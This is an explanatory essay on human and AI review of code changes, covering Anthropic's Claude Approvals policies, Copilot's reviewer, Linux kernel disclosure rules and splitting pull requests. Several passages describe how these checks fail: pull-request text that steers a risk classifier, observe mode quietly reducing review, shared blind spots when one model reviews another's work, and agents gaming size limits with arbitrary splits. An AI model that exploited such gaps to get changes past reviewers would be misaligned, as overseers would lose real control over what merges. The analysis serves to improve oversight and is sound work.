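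In March, Anthropic was already running Code Review on nearly every pull request before approval, and the share receiving substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%. Code Review found something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, though some may have ignored wrong findings without marking them. A review took about 20 minutes on average.

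Claude Ship combines Code Review with two newer agents, PR Steward and Claude Approvals. PR Steward repairs failing checks, resolves conflicts with other changes and responds to reviewers' comments, according to *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026). After each update it explains what it changed and how to undo it, but it does not approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals can approve a pull request where the customer's policy allows. A developer can also type `/ship` in Claude Code, which opens a pull request, reviews it and keeps working on problems for up to seven days, according to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026).

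The policy is a file in the repository. Each rule names some files, how many "seats" people must fill, and whether Claude may approve the change, only comment on it, or block it. Rules can also depend on facts, such as the number of changed lines, or on a classifier's answer to a question such as how risky the change is. When several rules match, the strictest applies. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that the software reads the policy from the main code, so a pull request can't loosen the rules that apply to it.

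By default, a pull request's author can fill a seat in an approval rule without approving anything. A rule with one seat therefore requires nobody else, and a rule with two seats requires only one independent reviewer. KIberblick's *Claude Ship* (2026) shows how a team can exclude the author if it wants someone else to review the change. The team must also make the Approvals check compulsory in GitHub, since otherwise a pull request can merge without meeting the policy.

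### Three changes under one policy

Suppose the online shop from the earlier examples adopts this policy and makes both its tests and the Approvals check compulsory:

| Files | People needed | What Claude may do |
|---|---|---|
| Help pages | None | Approve, if Code Review passes |
| All program code | One, who may be the author | Approve, if Code Review passes |
| Payment code | Two, neither of them the author | Comment |

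Another rule asks for a person other than the author whenever Code Review does not pass.

An agent opens the first pull request to correct a spelling mistake on the returns page. Code Review finds nothing wrong, Claude approves, and the change can merge without a person looking at it. Few people would object to that, but the same rule would also cover an edit that gave customers 30 days instead of 14 to return goods, which could cost the shop a lot of money.

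In the second pull request, a developer has an agent add the reminder for invoices still unpaid after 14 days. The pull request is in the developer's name, so the developer counts as the one person required, but may not have opened the diff. As before, the agent's code fails to exclude customers who dispute their bills. Code Review may catch the mistake, since it examines the code around the change. If it doesn't, the policy doesn't require a person to review the change, because the reminder code is outside the payment folder.

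The third pull request changes one line in the payment code, raising the largest refund that staff can give without a manager. It matches the rules for both program code and payment code, so the stricter rule applies, and two people other than the author must approve it.

Two people have to approve one line, while several hundred lines of reminder code may get no human review. This could be a reasonable use of their time if whoever wrote the policy guessed correctly where the serious mistakes would be. The shop could add a classifier that checks whether a change affects what customers owe and, if so, requires another person to review it.

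Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, recommends using classifiers only to add reviewers, never to remove them. Anthropic's documentation warns that the text an author writes in a pull request can steer a classifier's answer. If classifiers can only add reviewers, a misleading description can at worst leave the ordinary rule in place. Mawer mainly objects to a permissive starter policy in the documentation, under which the author's seat is enough for almost every change once Code Review passes. Anthropic's overview page shows a stricter example, with two seats and no approval from Claude.

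### What a trial in observe mode can miss

Anthropic recommends starting in observe mode, in which the software posts the decision it would have made but approves nothing. *Claude Ship* advises customers to enforce the policy once the software's decisions match those of their reviewers.

A policy can easily match human reviewers who approve nearly everything. If they approve 95 of 100 pull requests, a policy that approves all 100 agrees with them 95% of the time. A team would learn more from examining the five disagreements and checking some of the agreements for faults that both the reviewers and the policy missed.

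A trial can also reduce review by accident. ryanvale (2026), in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用*, explains that even in observe mode, automatic Code Reviews usually stop for pull requests whose files all fall under the new policy, unless a matching rule requires them. The Approvals check then typically finishes as "neutral", which GitHub treats as a pass, so a team might not notice that its pull requests are getting less review than before the trial.

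### Similar policies at other companies

GitHub had already let Copilot's reviewer approve pull requests in September. According to GitHub, administrators who turn the feature on can choose which files Copilot may approve, and a new commit cancels its approval. Even with the feature off, each Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready, which does not count towards the required approvals. In August, GitHub had announced in *Copilot code review* (2026) that Copilot could automatically review pull requests from bots, including its own cloud agent. In November, GitHub added a setting that matches the depth of Copilot's review to the change, so that routine changes get a quick review.

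*We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a company that sorts changes into two risk levels. High-risk changes need approval from a person other than the author, while low-risk ones need one approval from a person or an AI reviewer. The AI reviewer is Claude Opus, running in the company's own automated checks. It labels the pull requests it approves, and the team uses the labels in a weekly review of the process. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) describes a more statistical approach that combines review by a language model with a risk score for each diff.

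OpenAI and Cursor also have a model apply written rules, but the model checks an agent's actions during a session, as in Claude Code's auto mode, and does not decide whether a finished pull request may merge. Companies can adapt the policy that OpenAI's reviewer applies. Cursor uses a classifier to judge how much is at stake in the next action.

### Whether reading is a poor proxy for risk

The Claude Code team defends its process by arguing that "did a human read the code?" is an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. This argument has considerable merit, since a recorded approval doesn't show how closely anyone read the change. In March, Anthropic described a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication, the part of a service that checks who is logging in. Code Review caught it, and the engineer said they would have missed it.

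Reading everything was also more practical when people wrote code slowly. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) points out that a senior engineer could once read code faster than a junior could write it. That is no longer true, and Understanding Data's *AI Code Review* argues that people who try to read everything end up rubber-stamping dangerous and routine changes alike.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much concentrating attention could help. A team has ten hours to review 100 changes. Ten are risky, and three of those contain a serious fault. The other 90 together contain 0.9 faults on average. A reviewer has a 10% chance of catching a fault by reading a change for six minutes, and a 60% chance by reading it for an hour.

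| How the team spends ten hours | Faults caught, on average |
|---|---|
| Six minutes on every change | 0.39 |
| One hour on each risky change | 1.8 |
| One hour on each of ten changes, with one of the three faulty ones wrongly left out | 1.2 |

Even if the classifier misses a third of the faulty risky changes, the team does better than it would by spreading its time evenly. On these assumptions, the advantage disappears only if the classifier misses almost four fifths of them. The argument depends on attention being scarce. If the team cuts the ten hours to three because the classifier seems to be working, it catches about 0.54 faults at best and loses most of the gain. Such a cut is a real possibility because the Claude Code team's stated aim is to use as little human time as it can without raising reverts or incidents.

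A classifier's risk rating is also a proxy, and it can fail on the changes that matter most. The change to the shop's reminder code looked ordinary, but a person who read it might remember the disputed bills, and that chance is lost if nobody reads it.

Reading code also helps a team understand it, as Wang and the other authors acknowledge. *From Peer Review to Self-Review* argues that much of the first review, through which colleagues used to learn about each other's work, now takes place between one developer and an agent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. That was probably true of most large programs before AI. But when part of a program breaks, the team still needs somebody who understands that part, and reverts and incidents reveal a loss of knowledge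 only slowly.

### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

paddo agrees with the team about reading but objects that every AI reviewer in its process is Claude. A second agent with a fresh context can catch slips that the first agent made, but the two may have the same blind spots.

Suppose one Claude reviewer misses 20% of serious bugs. Five reviewers whose misses were independent would all miss a given bug about 0.03% of the time. But if half of those misses come from blind spots that every copy shares, five reviewers together still miss about 10% of serious bugs, and adding more hardly helps.

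In the blogger's own process, Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews changes after Claude. Between 20 September and 27 October, 51 of these reviews covered a change that Claude had already reviewed. Of those, 45 found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and 29 found a serious one. Codex and Grok each found that a refund could count twice after the payment service timed out. Another model found that one user could read another's files.

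The 29 serious finds are less independent than they look, because several reviews often covered the same change. The reviews reported 44 serious bugs across only about ten changes, and 12 of the 29 came from a single large pull request. Some of the bugs were new, since the author had added commits between the two reviews. Claude's reviews ran at medium effort, and a small model extracted the counts from the reports, with only spot checks by paddo. The blogger calls the result a signal and not a benchmark, which seems right.

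The log also has no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. There is a little evidence that it would have missed some. When paddo replayed real changes, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, no model from any company passed, so using models from several companies reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

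About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong, so a second reviewer also creates more checking work. That rate isn't comparable with the 1% of findings that Anthropic's engineers marked as incorrect, because verifiers had already filtered those findings.

The Claude Code team has some protection from shared blind spots. Code that doesn't compile fails the build whichever model wrote it, and employees who use a feature before its release may notice faults that Claude missed. Tests help less if Claude wrote them, because an agent that misunderstood what the shop wanted can repeat the mistake in the test. The incidents in the reviewer's test set help with kinds of fault that have already caused harm.

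### How the low-risk category can widen

A policy that starts with spelling corrections can expand to cover most of a program, and Anthropic expects some expansion. Its *Running an AI-native engineering org* still calls for human experts on security-sensitive code, but says the need for people may change with the next model. Expanding the policy makes sense if the models really are better. The risk is that a team expands it because nothing has visibly gone wrong, when the faults can take a year to appear.

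The team tracks human approvals per pull request, human comments and time spent waiting for a person. All three improve when the classifier rates more changes as low-risk, so these measures could encourage low-risk ratings. Any resulting harm would appear later, if at all, in reverts and incidents.

Claude Approvals always requires a person to approve changes to the policy and to the instructions for its classifiers. The company with two risk levels likewise treats its classification script as high-risk. Mawer points out that Anthropic's list of protected files leaves out CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which tell agents how to write code. An edit to one of these files could affect every later change, but the permissive policy doesn't require anyone besides the author to approve it. The `/ship` command refuses to commit changes to CLAUDE.md, but a developer can still commit them separately.

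The category could also widen without anyone editing a file, because a classifier's answer depends on the model behind it. A newer model may classify as routine a change that an older one classified as risky, so the same approved wording could let different changes through.

A team could check for this by having people closely review a random sample of the changes that needed no human approval, but the sample would have to be large to be reassuring. If reviewers found no serious faults in 300 changes, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a team merging 1,000 such changes a week would let through about ten serious faults each week.

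## Rules that make approval stricter or the unit smaller

Anthropic responded to a shortage of review time by letting software approve more changes. Other organisations have kept a person answerable for every change, or have made each change smaller. How much a person accepts at once is partly a choice, because an agent can split 1,200 lines across six pull requests instead of putting them all in one.

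### The Linux kernel: a person signs every patch

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, email their changes as patches, often in a series with a cover letter that explains the whole. A maintainer responsible for the affected part of the kernel decides whether to take them. The project has long asked for one logical change per patch, so reviewers receive a large feature in steps.

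According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent must not add a "Signed-off-by" line to a patch. Only a person can add one, and it certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. The certificate does not promise that the code works. A separate rule on the same page makes the submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code in the patch.

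The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to submit only what they understand and can defend. They should say which tools they used, which parts those tools affected and how they tested the result. If a few prompts produced most of the code, they should include the prompts. Spelling fixes and mechanical renames are exempt. Maintainers may treat a generated patch like any other, ask for more testing or an explanation, or reject it outright. Contributors should expect extra scrutiny "in proportion to how much of it was generated", whereas if review time stays fixed, each line gets less scrutiny as the unit grows.

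If everyone follows these rules, the submitter reads the code before a maintainer does. But maintainers can't tell from a sign-off whether the submitter read the code, and the kernel's experience with disclosure suggests that even a visible rule is hard to enforce.

In 2025 it emerged that Sasha Levin, a kernel maintainer at Nvidia, had submitted a patch without disclosing that a language model had written all of it. Tom's Hardware reports that the patch made the kernel perform worse, although other developers had reviewed and tested it. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, admitted that the review had been inadequate, partly because the patch had no AI label. The eye-tracking experiment gives some support to that explanation, since reviewers spent longer on passages labelled as AI output.

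Later that year Levin pushed the maintainers to agree on a written policy, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. The policy arrived with Linux 7.0 in 2026 and called for contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model. By July, kernel developer Jeff Layton wanted to remove the tag because many people left it out, it gave AI companies free advertising, and its purpose was unclear. Pinchart (2026) replied on the mailing list that the general guidelines would still call for disclosure. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches.

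The project first shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". In October, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that only about 10% of 18,533 commits in the coming release carried it, though developers believed AI use was much more common. If the true share was 40%, a third of the untagged commits would also have involved AI, and a maintainer who relaxed because a commit had no tag would often be mistaken.

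The current documentation no longer asks for the tag. *Corporate Linux* (2026), from the personal blog LPAR, quotes a report by the Linux news site LWN that maintainers still want contributors to describe AI use in the cover letter. It objects that nobody will be able to tell readily whether AI-generated code caused a defect. That is a real loss, but a tag on one commit in ten was already a poor basis for judging that.

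The kernel's developers are not trying to keep AI out, but Torvalds argues that contributors should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes developers running several models on each patch to filter out invented findings. The submitter is still responsible for the code.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

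Amazon reportedly tightened approval after a run of failures on its shopping site in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. The newspaper's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change.

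Amazon denies that it introduced the rule and told Fortune that these engineers do not need such a sign-off (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). In a statement, Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, adds that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but the reference was gone before the meeting. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the rule ever took effect.

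Treadwell also announced temporary "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that it covers roughly 335 systems. A rule based on which system is being changed is easier to apply than one based on AI use, because it doesn't depend on engineers disclosing which tools they used.

Under the reported sign-off rule, a senior engineer would inspect the finished change. That could catch a mistake a less experienced author missed, but it would do little to stop an engineer from acting on bad advice without submitting any code. It would also take up senior engineers' time, and a shortage of that time was already delaying approvals at one company in Chen and Stratton's study.

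### Inspecting a plan, an explanation or evidence

A team can also ask for something to inspect besides the diff. Suppose the online shop wants to sell gift cards, and an agent will need about 1,200 lines of code to add them. A customer may pay for part of an order with a gift card and the rest with a bank card. If they cancel, the shop should return each part to the card it came from.

With plan approval, a developer reads about a page of text before the agent writes any code. If the agent intends to store balances in the wrong database, for example, the developer can correct it with almost no effort. Disagreements about design accounted for ten of the 30 rejected pull requests in Nachuma and Zibran's sample, and a plan might have revealed some of those earlier. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, though the figure doesn't show how many of those plans were bad.

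A sound plan can still leave out an important detail. A developer could easily approve "Refund cancelled orders" without asking which card gets the money. The agent may also depart from the plan once it starts work. A reviewer still has to compare the code with the plan, but the plan gives them a clearer idea of what to look for.

Asking the author to explain the change lets the reviewer check the author's reasoning, and may reveal that the author never read the code. Many respondents in Newman and colleagues' survey had met authors who couldn't explain their changes. A written explanation is weak evidence of understanding when a model can write it, but a specific question is harder to answer without understanding the code. For example, the shop's reviewer might ask what happens when someone cancels an order paid for with two cards. An author who has misunderstood the refund rules could still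 give a confident but wrong answer.

Evidence of behaviour can include test results, a recording of the program in use or a reproducer, which is a small program or set of steps that makes a bug appear. The Linux kernel's current rules for AI-assisted bug fixes require an attempt at a reproducer for any bug that isn't trivial. The assistant must then write a fix, build it, check that it works, using the reproducer if there is one, and state anything it could not build, test or reproduce. According to the kernel documentation, maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. The assistant may not send the report itself, so a person has to look at it first.

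A reviewer who runs the reproducer before and after the fix can see that the bug is gone, which is often more convincing than reading the diff. They learn much less about behavior the reproducer doesn't test. Levin's patch had passed testing too. At the shop, a recording of a customer buying and spending a gift card would show no problem, because it wouldn't include a cancelled order.

### One change of 1,200 lines or six of 200

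The agent could instead submit the gift card feature as six pull requests, each building on the one before. Developers call this a stack. The pull requests might add the database table, the purchase page, payment, cancellation, emails and a page for staff, in that order. At the 300 lines an hour used in the earlier examples, the reviewer needs four hours to read the code either way.

| | One pull request of 1,200 lines | Six pull requests of 200 lines |
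|---|---|---|
| Full reading | 4 hours | 40 minutes each, 4 hours in total |
| What a reviewer with two hours can do | Read 600 lines, then approve or hold up all 1,200 | Read and approve three parts, and leave three waiting |
| Share inspected if they approve | 50% | 100% of the three approved parts |
| Code on the screen at each decision | The whole feature | One part |
| Decisions | 1 | 6 |

The main advantage of splitting a pull request into six parts is that the reviewer can stop after three without approving unread code. The other three stay visibly unapproved, whereas a half-read pull request with an approval looks fully reviewed. A reviewer in a hurry could still spend 20 minutes on each part and approve all six after reading only half of each, so splitting helps only if the team is willing to let some parts wait.

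Splitting also makes reviewers more likely to pay attention to each file. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, developers were more likely to miss some defects when they were in the last file of a change. With six pull requests, the code for cancelling an order no longer comes after hundreds of lines about purchases and payments. Reviewers can also finish each part within the 60 to 90 minutes recommended for a session in the Cisco study. But a disciplined reviewer could get much of the same benefit by reading the large pull request in several sittings.

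Reviewing a feature in parts makes it harder to see how the parts interact. Suppose the payment part restores a gift card's balance when the order is cancelled, and the cancellation part returns the full price to the customer's bank card. Each looks correct alone, but together they refund the gift-card portion twice. Someone reading the whole feature could compare the two passages, but someone reviewing the parts on different days has to remember the first when they reach the second. Rereading 100 lines of earlier code before each of the last five parts would add an hour and 40 minutes, raising the total from four hours to five hours and 40 minutes.

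The order of the parts matters too. If the reviewer rejects the database design in the first pull request, they may never have to read the original version of the other 1,000 lines. But merging the early parts straight away commits the team to a design before anyone has reviewed the last parts. Changes to an early part can also alter later parts that someone has already approved, and those then need another review.

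A size limit encourages splitting but controls only the number of lines in each pull request. An agent can obey a 200-line limit by cutting the feature at arbitrary points, leaving the reviewer with six fragments that make little sense separately. The limit would also block a harmless rename in 600 places while allowing a 24-line change to the refund rules, so a team needs exceptions for mechanical edits. Agents can also fill the queue with small pull requests as easily as with large ones, unless the team limits how many each developer can have open.

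Recent measurements don't settle how small a change should be. Larger agent pull requests were less likely to merge in Nachuma and Zibran's data, but Rahman and colleagues' results on later bug fixes are a reason not to split changes as finely as possible. Both studies compared different changes, and whoever wrote each change had chosen its size. To measure the effect of splitting, researchers would have to plant defects in a change, then give it whole to some reviewers and in parts to others.

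### When small approvals become routine

A reviewer asked for six approvals can consider each one carefully or just click through them. Permission prompts are much smaller than a 200-line pull request, yet the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A stack could cause milder approval fatigue, particularly if the first three parts look harmless and the fourth, cancellation, introduces the double refund.

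Suppose a reviewer approves 10% of pull requests without reading them, whatever their size, and each lapse is independent. If a 1,200-line change arrives as one pull request, there is a 10% chance that all of it goes unread. If it is split into six smaller ones, there is almost no chance that all of it goes unread, but a 47% chance that at least one part does. On average, 120 lines go unread in both cases.

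If the extra decisions raise the rate of unread approvals to 20%, the average doubles to 240 lines and the team's review gets worse by this measure. If shorter diffs make people more willing to read and the rate falls to 5%, the average halves to 60 lines. The outcome probably depends on how many other pull requests are waiting.

A team can make fewer approval decisions by splitting a change only where each part makes sense alone. The shop might put payment and cancellation in one 400-line pull request, because a reviewer needs to see both to check the refunds. That pull request would take 80 minutes to read, and the whole change would need five approvals instead of six.
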